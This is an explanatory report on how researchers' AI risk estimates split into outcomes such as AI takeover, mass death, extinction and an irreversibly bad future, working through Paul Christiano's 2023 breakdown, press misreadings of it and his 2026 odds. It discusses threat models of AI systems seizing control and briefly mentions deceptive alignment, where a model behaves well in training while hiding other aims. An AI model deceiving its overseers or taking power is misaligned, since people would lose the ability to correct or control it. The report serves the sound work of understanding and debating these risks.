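# Outcome-by-outcome breakdowns of individual researchers' AI risk estimates

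## One number, several outcomes

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence often ask each other for their p(doom), the probability they assign to AI leading to disaster. The notation is borrowed from mathematics, where p(x) means the probability of x. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used the term first, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and, increasingly, AI. For years it was used mainly within that circle. Newspapers picked it up in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4 and two of the scientists behind modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn publicly about where the technology was heading. Journalists now routinely ask executives and researchers for their p(doom), and the answers range from practically zero to 99.99%.

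People who give a p(doom) may be estimating different outcomes. Doom is "in the eye of the beholder", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an explainer of September 2026. Some people mean that every human dies, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a world in which people survive but no longer run things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, disliked the term, partly because people with the same number may have entirely different pictures of what will happen, according to *Yudkowsky on “Don't use p(doom)”*, a LessWrong post of 2025. A commenter under the post objected that the term could refer to AI takeover, human extinction, extinction caused by takeover or the loss of all future value, and thought the probabilities of these were "pretty different".

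The time frame varies too. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists some of the meanings people give the term: AI kills us within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, or shortly after someone builds an AI as generally capable as a human. King adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means at any time in the future.

Some researchers avoid part of this confusion by giving separate probabilities for different bad outcomes. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published a much-quoted breakdown of this kind in 2023. This report covers breakdowns by outcome, which assign probabilities to ways the world might end up, such as with AIs in charge or with nobody left alive. Other estimates are broken down by the causal steps required for a catastrophe. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), for example, assigns a probability to each of six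 premises and arrives at about 5% for a catastrophe by 2070, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%.

### Four outcomes

AI takeover means that AI systems that do not share human aims gain effective power over the world. This can happen without anyone dying. Researchers define the term slightly differently, and Ryan Greenblatt defines it unusually carefully in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written for the AI safety research group Redwood Research. He counts only cases where AIs flagrantly go against their developers' intentions, answer to no other group of humans, and end up with practically all the power of Earth's civilisation. He excludes worlds where AIs gain their power by trading with people and mostly keep their agreements, and worlds where emulated human minds hold an appreciable share of the power. Neither his definition nor the broader one above covers a general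 who conquers the world with an army of obedient robots, because a human would still be giving the orders.

"Most humans die" means that a catastrophe kills more than half of the people then living, which is the threshold Christiano had in mind for his own estimate. A war that killed three billion of today's eight billion people would not reach it. The Black Death, among the worst disasters on record, killed perhaps a tenth of the world's population. The definition includes deaths from any cause, whether a war between states or a massacre by machines.

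Extinction means that no humans remain alive, so its probability can be much lower than the probability that nearly everyone dies. Someone who expects AIs to kill all but a few thousand people, and to keep those few out of scientific curiosity, can put extinction near zero and the death of most humans near certainty. Greenblatt, who is concerned with extinction that follows from a takeover, requires that every human be dead within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. He counts people who agreed to have their minds copied into computers as still alive. He also would not count it as extinction if humanity made an informed choice to end when it could have continued.

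An irreversibly bad future, also called an existential catastrophe in the literature, is one in which humanity permanently loses most of what its future could have been. Carlsmith takes his version from the philosopher Toby Ord, who speaks of the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow also count.

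This last definition compares the future with what might have been. Nathan Barnard's *Taboo P(doom)* describes a future in which everyone who is born lives a very good life, yet humanity misses 99.99% of the value it could have achieved. A total utilitarian, who judges a future by adding up the well-being of everyone who ever lives, would see an enormous loss because so many happy people never come to exist. Someone who thinks that failing to create a happy person harms nobody might see very little wrong. These two could agree about everything that will happen in the coming century and still give different probabilities for an irreversibly bad future.

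### How the outcomes overlap

Each of the four outcomes either happens or does not, which gives sixteen possible combinations. If no humans are alive, then most humans have died and humanity's future is lost. Most people who write about the subject also treat a takeover as an irreversibly bad future. These two constraints leave eight combinations. One is the future in which none of the four outcomes happens, and the other seven appear below with an example of each.

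| What happens | AI takeover | Most humans die | Extinction | Irreversibly bad future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIs take power and leave people alive | yes | no | no | yes |
| AIs take power and a minority of people survive | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AIs take power and everyone dies | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| States fight a war with AI-designed weapons; the survivors rebuild | no | yes | no | no |
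| States fight the same war; the survivors never recover | no | yes | no | yes |
| Terrorists release an AI-designed plague that kills everyone | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A human dictatorship uses AI to make itself permanent | no | no | no | yes |

Takeover and mass death are largely separate outcomes, since either can happen without the other. The future can also be ruined with everyone still alive, whether the new rulers are machines or people.

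One column involves a judgement about whether the future under AI rule would be bad, which the word "takeover" doesn't settle. Carlsmith therefore includes a separate premise, the last of his six, that the disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe. Greenblatt thinks a takeover that spared everyone would still probably make the future much less good. A few people would even dispute the entries for extinction. One commenter under Barnard's post imagines conscious machines that replace humanity and spread a rich culture through the universe, and finds this "maybe not so bad". Anyone who shares that view would need a separate entry for that outcome.

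### Adding and multiplying

The probabilities in a breakdown can't simply be added when the outcomes overlap. Extinction, for example, always involves the death of most humans. If someone gives 20% for the death of most humans and 15% for extinction, the chance of at least one of them is 20%, not 35%, because the 20% already includes the 15%. Subtracting 15% from 20% gives a 5% chance that most people die but some survive.

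The seven rows of the table are exclusive, meaning that at most one of them can happen, so their probabilities can be added. A person who assigned a probability to each row could calculate the probability of any of the four outcomes by adding the probabilities of the rows marked "yes" in its column.

Takeover and the death of most humans are neither nested nor exclusive, so the sum of their probabilities is too high by the amount of the overlap:

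P(takeover or most die) = P(takeover) + P(most die) − P(both)

Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI takeover at 30%, of most humans dying at 20%, and of both at 10%. The chance of at least one is then 40%. Without the figure for both, a reader would know only that it is between 30%, if most humans die only in a takeover, and 50%, if the two never happen together.

Survey questions can also combine several outcomes. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the chance that AI would lead, within a hundred years, to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, which doesn't separate the chance of extinction from the chance of losing power.

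The last tool is conditional probability, the probability of one thing supposing that another happens. A vertical bar stands for "supposing", so that P(extinction | takeover) is the chance that everyone dies if AIs take over. Multiplying it by the chance of a takeover gives the chance that both happen:

P(takeover and extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction | takeover)

Readers can easily confuse the conditional figure with the overall one. Someone who puts the chance of a takeover at 10%, and the chance of extinction if one happens at 50%, puts the chance of extinction through takeover at 5%.

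### Two people who both say 30%

Vera and Tom are invented. Each of them, when asked for a p(doom), says 30%.

Vera puts the probability of AI takeover at 30%. If one happens, she gives a 90% chance that everyone dies, so her probability of extinction is 0.30 × 0.90, or 27%. The other 3% is her probability of a takeover with survivors.

Tom gives a 25% chance of AI takeover and a 5% chance of a permanent human dictatorship that relies on AI to watch and police its subjects. He treats the two as mutually exclusive, since AIs hold power in one and people in the other, so his probability of either is 30%. But he suspects that AIs in power would mostly leave people alone, and gives only a 10% chance of extinction if they take over. He expects the dictatorship to keep its subjects alive, so his total probability of extinction is 0.25 × 0.10, or 2.5%.

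Vera thinks human extinction is almost eleven times as likely as Tom does. Their estimates also differ in extinction share, the part of a person's total that consists of extinction. Hers is 27 out of 30, or 90%, while his is 2.5 out of 30, or about 8%.

If Tom published his breakdown as a bare list (takeover 25%, extinction 2.5%, dictatorship 5%), a reader might add the figures and report a total of 32.5%. That would count extinction twice, because Tom includes it only as part of a takeover.

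Suppose Vera and Tom both read a convincing argument that AIs would have reasons to keep humans alive, and each halves their estimate of the chance of extinction given a takeover. Vera's overall probability of extinction falls from 27% to 13.5%, and Tom's from 2.5% to 1.25%. Both still give a p(doom) of 30%, even though Vera now thinks extinction is 13.5 percentage points less likely.

Barnard's post gives a similar example, in which two people have the same p(doom). One means AIs that take humans apart for their atoms, while the other means a slow loss of power in which nobody dies and everyone might live very well. Barnard worries that preventing these two outcomes may take different measures.

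People can also give different numbers while believing much the same thing. A commenter under King's post imagines a conversation between Alice and Bob, who both think humanity will very likely lose power to AI and are not much concerned that AI will kill everyone. Alice counts the loss of power as doom, so she puts doom at 90%. Bob puts the loss of power at 95% but does not count it as doom, so he puts doom at about 5% and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob expects humans to stay in charge.

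## Paul Christiano's 2023 breakdown, line by line

Paul Christiano posted his breakdown on LessWrong in April 2023. He had earlier led OpenAI's work on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people want, and had helped invent a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. By 2023 he was running the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. He wrote the post largely because people had misread some numbers he gave on a podcast. One of them, reported in Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, was a 10–20% chance of AI takeover with many or most humans dead.

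The figures below are his estimates from April 2023. His more recent estimates cover much shorter periods. In November 2026 he told Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) in an interview that a takeover within one year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and according to Wells (2026, *Driverless*), he put the chance of one within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

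### Dying, and having a bad future

Christiano thought two confusions lay behind most misreadings of his views. One was treating dying and having a bad future as the same thing. He saw a good chance of futures that are bad but not deadly. His main example was AI systems taking over without killing everyone. By a takeover he meant that AI systems govern the world and humans have failed to build ones that share our values or care a lot about helping us. He allowed that such a world might not be "objectively terrible", but humanity would have given up control over its destiny, and he expected that to be pretty bad on average.

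People also confused dying from AI with dying soon after AI arrives. Suppose AI systems do several decades of research in a few years, the research produces a new kind of weapon, and two states use it on each other. Christiano would say that something other than AI killed the victims, even though AI had sped everything up. They would still die at about the same time as the victims of an AI takeover, and he wasn't sure most people would find the difference comforting.

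### The figures as he gave them

The post has three headline probabilities, each with parts.

| Outcome | Probability | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15%: AI systems that humans build take over |
| | | 7%: those systems don't take over, but they build smarter AI, and a takeover comes later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11%: because of an AI takeover |
| | | 9%: for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism |
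| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22%: AI takeover |
| | | 9%: "additional extinction" |
| | | 15%: some other failure during a period of fast technological change |

The headline figures cover overlapping outcomes, so their sum of 88% is meaningless. The 46% includes the full 22% for takeover and the full 20% for mass death.

Christiano defines powerful AI as AI that can make human labour obsolete, and his ten-year window starts when someone builds it. One reader pointed out that if powerful AI arrived in 2045 and killed everyone in 2054, Christiano's ten-year figure would include the disaster, while a forecast of the risk by 2050 would not.

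Christiano splits the takeover figure into 15% and 7% according to who builds the AI that takes over. The 15% is for AI that humans build, and it includes any takeover before human mental labour is basically obsolete. The 7% is for cases where the AI that humans build doesn't take over, but a later generation built by AI does. There is an 85% chance that the first kind of takeover doesn't happen, and in that case the chance of the second is 7/85, or about 8%.

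Christiano assigns 15% to each of two different outcomes. One is takeover by AI that humans build. The other is that humanity ruins its future without AIs taking over or most people dying. His examples are people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia and making unwise commitments.

### Why these numbers and not others

The post gives hardly any argument for the figures, but Christiano supplied some in his replies to readers. One reader asked how far his chance of avoiding a takeover depended on alignment research, including his own organisation's. He answered that it did not depend much on that research, and that it was simply unclear how hard the problem was. He listed questions that nobody could yet settle: whether deceptive alignment occurs, meaning that a model behaves well in training only because it is hiding different aims; whether a model trained to answer easy questions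 honestly will also answer hard ones honestly; and how much intellectual work AI systems will be doing before they are able to take over. He had little sympathy for people who were confident that the danger is real and hard to fix, or for people who were confident of the opposite. His 22% probability of takeover fits that attitude, since it treats takeover as a serious risk but not as the expected outcome.

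In another reply, Christiano summarized the view behind the rest of the list. He wrote that takeover is a real possibility and not an exotic one. He thought that by the time anyone builds powerful AI, the world will probably be changing so fast that a great deal will happen in the following ten years. He considered the world fairly robust against extinction but not against takeover or other failures, because in those cases "there is no outer feedback loop keeping things on the rails". That may explain why he gave 9% to mass death without a takeover and 15% to the other failures, which leave most people alive.

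### The same figures as exclusive outcomes

Christiano's list is easier to use once its overlapping outcomes are separated. Takeover has 22 percentage points. Of these, 11 involve the death of most people, and the other 11 are for takeovers where most people are still alive at the end of the ten years. The 9 points for other mass death and the 15 for other failure stay the same. Together these outcomes total 46 points, which leaves 54 for everything else.

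| Exclusive outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover, most people dead within ten years | 11% |
| AI takeover, most people still alive after ten years | 11% |
| No takeover, most people dead within ten years | 9% |
| No takeover, most people alive, future irreversibly ruined in some other way | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |
| Total | 100% |

The rows add up to the totals in the post. Takeover is 11 + 11 = 22, mass death is 11 + 9 = 20, and the irreversibly bad future is 11 + 11 + 9 + 15 = 46.

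This table is coarser than the list of seven bad futures in the previous section. Christiano's first 11% covers both takeovers that leave a remnant of humanity alive and takeovers that leave nobody. He also counts all 9 points of mass death without takeover toward the 46, so he assigns no probability to a war that kills most people but lets the survivors recover.

Several readers illustrated how the outcomes in Christiano's breakdown overlap. One made a spreadsheet with a hundred rows, one for each percentage point, and marked which of Christiano's lines each point belonged to. Michael Trazzi drew a flow diagram in which possible futures branch and some branches rejoin, so that deaths from takeover and deaths from other causes are combined at the end. In *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, Young (2023) included Trazzi's diagram and an interactive model Young had made,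 and cautioned that the specific flows in the diagram were probably guesses.

They had to be guesses because Christiano doesn't give enough detail in the post. He says that 11 points of takeover involve mass death, and that 15 points of takeover come from AI that humans build and 7 from later AI, but he never says how the 11 divide between the 15 and the 7. The spreadsheet's maker noticed this and added a note that the block for takeover deaths could move up or down by a row or two.

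The figures set wide limits. Later AI accounts for only 7 points, so at least 4 of the 11, and possibly all of them, must come from AI that humans build. If AI that humans build takes over, the chance that most people die within the ten years is therefore between 27% (4/15) and 73% (11/15). If later AI takes over, the chance could be anything from 0% to 100%. The breakdown doesn't show whether an early takeover by less capable AI would be deadlier than a late one by more capable AI.

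### What the remaining 54% contains

The 54% comes from subtracting Christiano's 46% from 100%. He never gives that number himself or calls it the chance that things go well, though it is easy to read it that way.

A commenter under Young's post explained that the remainder isn't all good news, because a future can be bad without being irreversibly messed up. The commenter imagined a dictatorship in which AI keeps a single immortal human in power. This clearly wouldn't be a good future, but whether it is irreversible depends on one person's psychology over thousands of years, which nobody knows. People seem to become slightly more agreeable as they age, and that trend might continue. The dictator might also forget old grudges, or change after reading the classics for ten thousand years. If the tyranny eventually ended and civilisation flourished, the long-run future would be fine, even though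 a great many people would have lived and died under the tyrant.

Under Christiano's definitions, that future falls within the 54%. The 54% also includes a war that kills three billion people, provided the survivors recover, and a civilisation that gets through the first ten years in good order but ruins itself in the thirtieth.

### What follows from the arithmetic

Christiano puts the chance of an irreversibly bad future at 46%, but more than half of that involves no mass death within ten years. Takeovers that leave most people alive account for 11 points and other failures for 15, which together make up 57% of the total. The remaining 20 points are his estimate of the chance that most people die in that period.

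AI takeover accounts for 22 of the 46 percentage points, or 48% of the total. The other 24 come from worlds where AIs never seize power, which left one reader unsure what to call the whole 46%. "AI risk" seemed wrong, since most of it isn't "from AI" as Christiano uses the phrase. Someone in the thread suggested calling it existential risk driven by explosive technological growth.

If Christiano learned that no takeover would ever happen, his probability of an irreversibly bad future within ten years of powerful AI would fall from 46% to about 31%, assuming the 22 points he had given to takeover spread over the remaining outcomes in proportion. The other bad outcomes hold 24 of the remaining 78 points, and 24/78 is about 31%. Subtracting takeover from the total gives only 24%, which is too low because it leaves the 22 points unassigned.

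Takeover and mass death overlap only partly in Christiano's estimates. Of the 20 percentage points he gives to mass death, 11 come from takeover and 9 from other causes. Those 11 points are also half of the 22 he gives to takeover, which suggests that about half of takeovers would kill most people within the ten years. Christiano told a reader that people's survival in the other half depends mainly on AI systems caring about humans at least a little.

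### "Most", and where extinction fits in

A reader found the word "dying" in the post ambiguous because it could mean that every human dies, or only most humans, all mammals, or all animals. The reader also wondered about a case where AI leaves a few people alive, but too few for humanity to continue after they grow old.

Christiano replied that his threshold was more than half, and added that his 20% was fairly close to the expected fraction of humans killed. That is a different quantity, the average of the possible death tolls as fractions of humanity, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if there were a 20% chance that everybody dies and an 80% chance that nobody does, the expected fraction would be 20%, or 1.6 billion deaths among the eight billion people alive.

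The two figures could have been far apart. A 20% chance that more than half of humanity dies is compatible with an expected fraction killed anywhere from 10% to 60%. It would be near 10% if those disasters killed just over half of humanity and nothing else killed anyone, and near 60% if they killed everyone and almost half of humanity died in every other future. Christiano's figures nearly agree, which suggests that he was mostly thinking of disasters that kill nearly everyone or hardly anyone, although other patterns could give the same result.

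(He also thought it very likely that many other animals would die if humans did. He had no strong view about insects.)

Christiano's breakdown gives no probability for literal extinction. The 46% figure includes a 9% "additional extinction probability", but a few lines earlier he gave that same 9% as the probability that most humans die for reasons other than takeover. In his reply to the reader, he said he had implicitly treated the two as very similar and admitted that this was imprecise. He thought it was "kind of close to true" but wasn't sure of his exact view.

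This assumption affects the 46%. A war that kills 70% of humanity shouldn't count towards that total if the survivors rebuild, because the future isn't irreversibly ruined. If 3 of the 9 points were disasters of this sort, the 46% would fall to 43%, while the 20% for mass death wouldn't change.

Christiano's 20% probability that most people die within ten years of powerful AI is also the upper limit on his probability of extinction in that period, since extinction would require most people to die. His probability of extinction could be a good deal lower, depending on how many of these catastrophes would leave survivors. One reader guessed that fewer than 70% of them would kill everyone, which would put extinction below 14%. The post gives no upper limit for extinction more than ten years after powerful AI.

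The same ceiling applies to his extinction share, which can be at most 20/46, or 43%, within the ten years, and is below 30% on the reader's guess. Vera, the invented forecaster from the previous section, had an extinction share of 90%, and Tom had one of 8%. Christiano's is somewhere between the two, but it can't be calculated exactly from his published figures.

### Ten years, or any time at all

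The claim that about half of takeovers kill most people comes from dividing 11% by 22%, but a reader who had charted the figures later noticed that they cover different periods. The 11% is part of the 20% for deaths within ten years of powerful AI, so it has the same time limit. The 22% for takeover has no time limit, and its smaller part is for a takeover "some day further down the line". The 11% therefore leaves out any takeover in which most people die only after the ten years.

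Write *d* for the probability of such late deaths, in percentage points. The chance that most people ever die because of a takeover, supposing that one happens, is then

P(most die | takeover) = (11 + *d*) / 22

The reader tried *d* = 3, which gives 14/22, or 64%. The lowest possible answer is 50%, when *d* is zero. The highest is 100%, if every takeover that spares people for the first ten years kills most of them later. Taken literally, the post implies only that at least half of takeovers kill most people.

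When a reader asked whether "further down the line" still meant within ten years of powerful AI, Christiano replied that almost all of his takeover probability fell within those ten years. He said he hadn't drawn that distinction in the post and that his views weren't precise enough to draw it.

Christiano described the 46% as the chance of ruining the future within ten years, but he included the whole 22% for takeover, which had no time limit. The sum is about right if nearly all takeovers come within ten years.

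The remark doesn't fully answer the objection to the 50%, because it is about when AIs seize power rather than when people die. AIs could take over in the eighth year, leave people alone for a while, and wreck the climate with their factories in the fifteenth. That takeover would count toward the 22%, but the deaths would come too late to count toward the 11%.

There is still some reason to think *d* is small. In a separate LessWrong discussion, Christiano gave a takeover "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" of involving billions of deaths, and he didn't mention a ten-year limit. That condition is slightly easier to meet than the death of most humans, which would take more than four billion deaths. If he puts the easier condition at about 50% with no time limit, he can hardly put the harder one at 64%. So "about half" is a fair account of his view, although the post's numbers don't establish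 it.

### With efforts at prevention

A reader asked whether Christiano's probabilities of disaster assumed that people would try to prevent it or that they wouldn't. He answered that they were all-things-considered estimates, which already took into account that "we will do our best to prevent AI risk".

Christiano also roughly estimated the chance of takeover if there were no policy effort to avoid it. He first said 50%, compared with 22% given realistic efforts. He then clarified that the 50% was for takeover by AI that humans build, so it should be compared with 15% instead. If people continued to make no effort indefinitely, he thought an eventual takeover was quite likely, perhaps 80–90%, supposing that nothing else went wrong first.

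| Takeover by | Realistic efforts | No effort to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| AI that humans build | 15% | about 50% |
| Any AI, eventually | 22% | perhaps 80–90% |

If these figures are taken at face value, prevention efforts cut the risk from AI that humans build by more than two thirds. Christiano warned against relying on the right-hand column because he didn't think "no effort" described a fully coherent situation. What counts as no effort depends on the definition, since companies would presumably still want their products to do what customers ask, and he thought this alone might be enough to deal with the problem. He also imagined developers selling AI to police forces and armies, which would use it to enforce existing laws and to win wars against opponents with AI of their own. He assumed that nobody would pass many new laws against AI and that AI developers would not become paramilitary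 forces.

The exchange began with a commenter who put the chance of disaster at 95% or more if AI governance turned out to be absent or mostly ineffective. This was partly a disagreement with Christiano's 50%, since he said he had so far found the arguments for takeover as a very strong default unpersuasive. But the commenter then explained that the 95% applied to a world whose efforts turn out to be insufficient for the actual danger, rather than one that makes no effort. If efforts are insufficient, the danger has by definition exceeded the precautions, so a very high number is less surprising.

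Christiano suggested that people who, unlike him, were confident that takeover is a real problem and hard to fix might reasonably just double his takeover probabilities. Doing so would raise 22% to 44%. Because the outcomes are exclusive, the others would share the remaining 56 points. If 31% of those are still bad, as in Christiano's original figures, they contribute about 17 points, and the total rises from 46% to about 61%. The increase is less than 22 points because some of the additional takeovers would happen in worlds that were going to go wrong anyway.

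### How precise the figures are

Christiano told readers to treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures", a joking way of saying that even the first digit is unreliable. He gave different numbers on different days, sometimes because he had learned something, but normally because the numbers were an imprecise expression of a belief that shifted from day to day. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. A reader suggested that he could instead report the average of these answers or the range they usually fall in.

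Swings of that size are bigger than some of the differences in his list. Takeover has 22 points and the other bad futures have 24, so takeover is under half of the total, but on another day it might well have been over half. The order of the 11 points for mass death from takeover and the 9 for mass death from other causes might well have flipped too. The 26 points without mass death are less sensitive to such swings. They would have to shrink almost to nothing before Christiano's bad futures became mostly deadly in the way Vera's are, and he also said in words that he saw a good chance of bad futures without extinction.

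Christiano also put more thought into some figures than others. Only the 15% for takeover by AI that humans build had any real connection with his work. He said he had thought about everything else a bit in passing. Those other outcomes make up 31 of the 46 percentage points, including all the deaths from war and terrorism and all the permanent dystopias. He didn't recommend deferring to him even on the 15%, and "definitely" not on the rest.

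Even the 15% was a rough estimate. In a later comment, Christiano put the chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI systems at 10–20%. He said he should probably think harder about the number at some point and revise it, but that he had no idea which way it would move.

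## What is lost when a breakdown is reported as one number

On the Bankless podcast, whose listeners misread him in 2023, Christiano gave a 10–20% chance of AI takeover with many or most humans dead, and maybe a "50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI systems reach human level. Bove (2023), in *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*, quoted both numbers.

Headline writers picked different numbers from Christiano's estimates. Al-Sibai reported the top of the first range, 10–20%, as a 20% chance of "AI apocalypse". The Independent's *ChatGPT creator says there’s 50% chance AI ends in ‘doom’* used the second number and told readers that Christiano saw a significant chance of AI leading to "the destruction of humanity". In *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, a preview for Bankless subscribers, Hoffman described the 10–20% as the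 chance of AI misalignment with a "catastrophic outcome for the human race". He didn't mention a takeover or the possibility of survivors.

Someone who saw both headlines could easily have thought that one was wrong, though none of these writers invented a number. The breakdown Christiano posted soon afterwards lets readers guess what he meant. The 50-50 is close to his 46% for an irreversibly bad future. The 10–20% is harder to place, because three of his figures fall within it: 11% for a takeover in which most people die within ten years, 15% for a takeover by AI that humans build, and 20% for most people dying from any cause. His words fit the 11% best, though "many" is looser than "most". Bove and Al-Sibai both print the word "with" in square brackets, so the reporters added the word that ties the deaths to the takeover.

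The Independent's version is the furthest from his view. His estimate of the chance of extinction within ten years of powerful AI was at most 20%, so a reader who took the 50% to mean destruction in that period would have thought his estimate was at least two and a half times what it was.

Al-Sibai also put a conditional statement under the headline. Christiano had said that if all the AI systems were trying to kill us, "they would definitely kill us", which leaves open how likely they are to try. In Bove's longer quotation, Christiano had just said that he didn't expect AI to come out of the blue and kill everyone. He thought the most likely way for people to die began with society deploying a great deal of AI everywhere.

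### Lists of people's numbers

A month before the podcast, the blogger Scott Alexander had published a widely read list of estimates. It put the computer scientist Scott Aaronson at 2%, the philosopher Will MacAskill at 3%, the median machine learning researcher at 5–10% and Christiano at 10–20%. The higher estimates were about 30% for the average person working on alignment, 35% for the forecaster Eli Lifland, 50% for the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky and more than 90% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. Alexander noted that Karnofsky had answered "a somewhat related question", but didn't state an outcome or a period for anyone else. He put his own estimate at about 33% and explained it in terms of whether "we die", so readers may take the other numbers the same way.

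Christiano's place on the list depends on which outcome is used. At 10–20%, he is fourth from the bottom of the eight entries. With his 46% estimate for an irreversibly bad future, he would rank above both the average alignment worker and Lifland.

The reader who wasn't sure what to call the 46% total knew the subject but was still surprised by it. The reader told Christiano that the two of them were "not as far part as I thought", having put the same outcome at 80–90% and supposed that Christiano's number was closer to 20% than to 50%. A figure of 20% would have put them 60 to 70 percentage points apart, but the actual gap was 34 to 44 points. The reader didn't explain where the 20% came from, but 10–20% was then circulating as Christiano's estimate.

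PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, from a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, gives more detail about what people meant. The notes beside the names show how little the entries have in common:

| Entry | What the note specifies |
|---|---|
| Vitalik Buterin, founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum | AI takeover |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Extinction in the next 30 years, if AI is unregulated |
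| Paul Christiano | Cumulative risks reach 50% with human-level AI |
| Machine learning researchers | Median answer, from 2022 |
| AI safety researchers | Mean answer of 44 people, from 2021 |

Hinton's number has a condition and a deadline, but the note on Buterin's gives neither. The two groups of researchers report different kinds of average, and a few very high answers can pull a mean well above the median. The note on Christiano uses the 50-50 remark, whereas Alexander's list had him at 10–20%. PauseAI acknowledges that people use different definitions and often leave out the time horizon, which it says makes comparison "a bit difficult". It also links to an app that helps visitors think about the probability of various outcomes, so it evidently sees the use of a breakdown.

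News reports often make similar lists without the notes. In September 2026 a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) presented this as a position that influential people had held for years. It cited Hinton's 10–20% for extinction, Elon Musk's "risk" of up to 20%, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's number is the highest, but its outcome is the vaguest, so he could easily think extinction less likely than Hubinger does.

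### Christiano's odds in 2026

Christiano gave new numbers three times that autumn. The first was in a post explaining why he had joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September. The other two were in November, in a talk at the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto that Hinton organises, and in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

| Occasion | Outcome | Period | Assumption | Odds |
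|---|---|---|---|---|
| September statement | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | One year | None; all things considered | 4% |
| September statement | The same | Three years | None; all things considered | 15% |
| Hinton Lectures | AI takeover | Three years | Development goes as fast as possible | "something like a coin flip" |
| Patel interview | AI takeover | One year | None stated | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
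| Patel interview | AI takeover | One year | Full speed, without precautions that slow developers much | Significantly more than 10% |
| Patel interview | Developers build superintelligence | One year | Nobody slows down | Maybe 1/3 |

Christiano could have held both of his three-year estimates, 15% and, two months later, about 50%, at the same time, because they rest on different assumptions. The 15%, from a footnote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), already allows for whatever governments and companies might do. The estimate of about 50% assumes that they do nothing to slow development. Christiano told the Toronto audience he hoped the real risk was lower, because he hoped governments would slow development, though he thought the risk would remain "exceptionally high" even then.

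The one-year figures are easier to compare and may be closer than they look. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, gave a natural reading of what Christiano told Patel. Taken literally, however, "more like 10% than 1%" can include his September figure of 4%, which is closer to 10% than to 1% in ratio terms (ten is 2.5 times four, while four is 4 times one). Christiano may have become more worried between September and November, but the two statements don't establish that.

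The one-in-three chance in the last row is about what developers build. Patel gave the interview a title about being 12 months away from AIs that "can overthrow the government". Whether such systems would use that ability depends partly on whether anyone could control them. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of making control possible.

### What he meant by takeover, and what he left out

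In Toronto, Christiano defined takeover as a situation in which AI systems are pursuing goals and "call the shots", as humans do now. Anyone who wanted to stop them, Donald Trump included, would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. This definition describes the AIs' power in more detail than his 2023 one, but it omits the condition that the AIs neither share our values nor care a lot about helping us. Unlike the 2023 definition, it would, taken literally, cover an AI government devoted to human welfare that nobody could remove.

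He may just have phrased it that way for a general audience, since he plainly didn't have a benevolent government in mind. He called takeover "a terrible situation", which is stronger than his 2023 remark that it might not be objectively terrible. His reason had changed less. He said that even if nobody died, a takeover would be "sort of the end of human sovereignty and self-determination".

The November odds therefore update only his 22% for takeover in the 2023 breakdown, and they cover much shorter periods. They don't update his 20% for most people dying or his 15% for humanity ruining its future in some other way.

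He described the risk of deaths in words rather than percentages. In the lecture passages that Wells quotes, he thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during the transition to AI rule, or shortly afterwards if humanity couldn't keep its environment habitable. In September he had written that "most people could die" if people permanently lost control of superintelligence.

A reader who wants an estimate of the chance that AI takes over and kills most people has to use his 2023 figures, which suggested that about half of takeovers would be that deadly. Applying that ratio to his newer takeover estimates gives 25% for a world that develops AI as fast as it can (half of 50%) and 5% for the coming year (half of 10%). Both results assume that he hasn't changed his mind about how deadly a takeover would be, and that the deaths come soon enough to fall within the period.

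### "AI will probably kill most of us"

The subtitle of Wells's newsletter summed up the lecture by attributing to Christiano the claim that most people will probably die. Christiano had said that if there were a takeover, it was reasonably likely that many people would die. The subtitle drops the takeover, turns "many" into "most" and, in the smallest of the three changes, turns "reasonably likely" into "probably". For the subtitle to follow from his odds, the chance of a takeover multiplied by the chance that it kills most people would have to exceed 50%, unless deaths from other causes made up the difference. A 50% chance of takeover would not be enough even if every takeover killed most people.

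Another line in the lecture may have suggested the subtitle. Christiano said that for most people in the room, "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". This compares causes of death, and the most likely of several causes can still be improbable. Let *p* be a listener's chance of dying in an AI accident, and suppose that the largest other killer accounts for a quarter of all other deaths. AI is then the likeliest cause whenever

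*p* > (1 − *p*) / 4

which is true for any *p* above 20%. Someone could agree with Christiano's sentence and still expect, with a probability of almost 80%, to die of something else. The threshold also depends on how finely one divides the alternatives. It falls if lung cancer and breast cancer count as separate causes.

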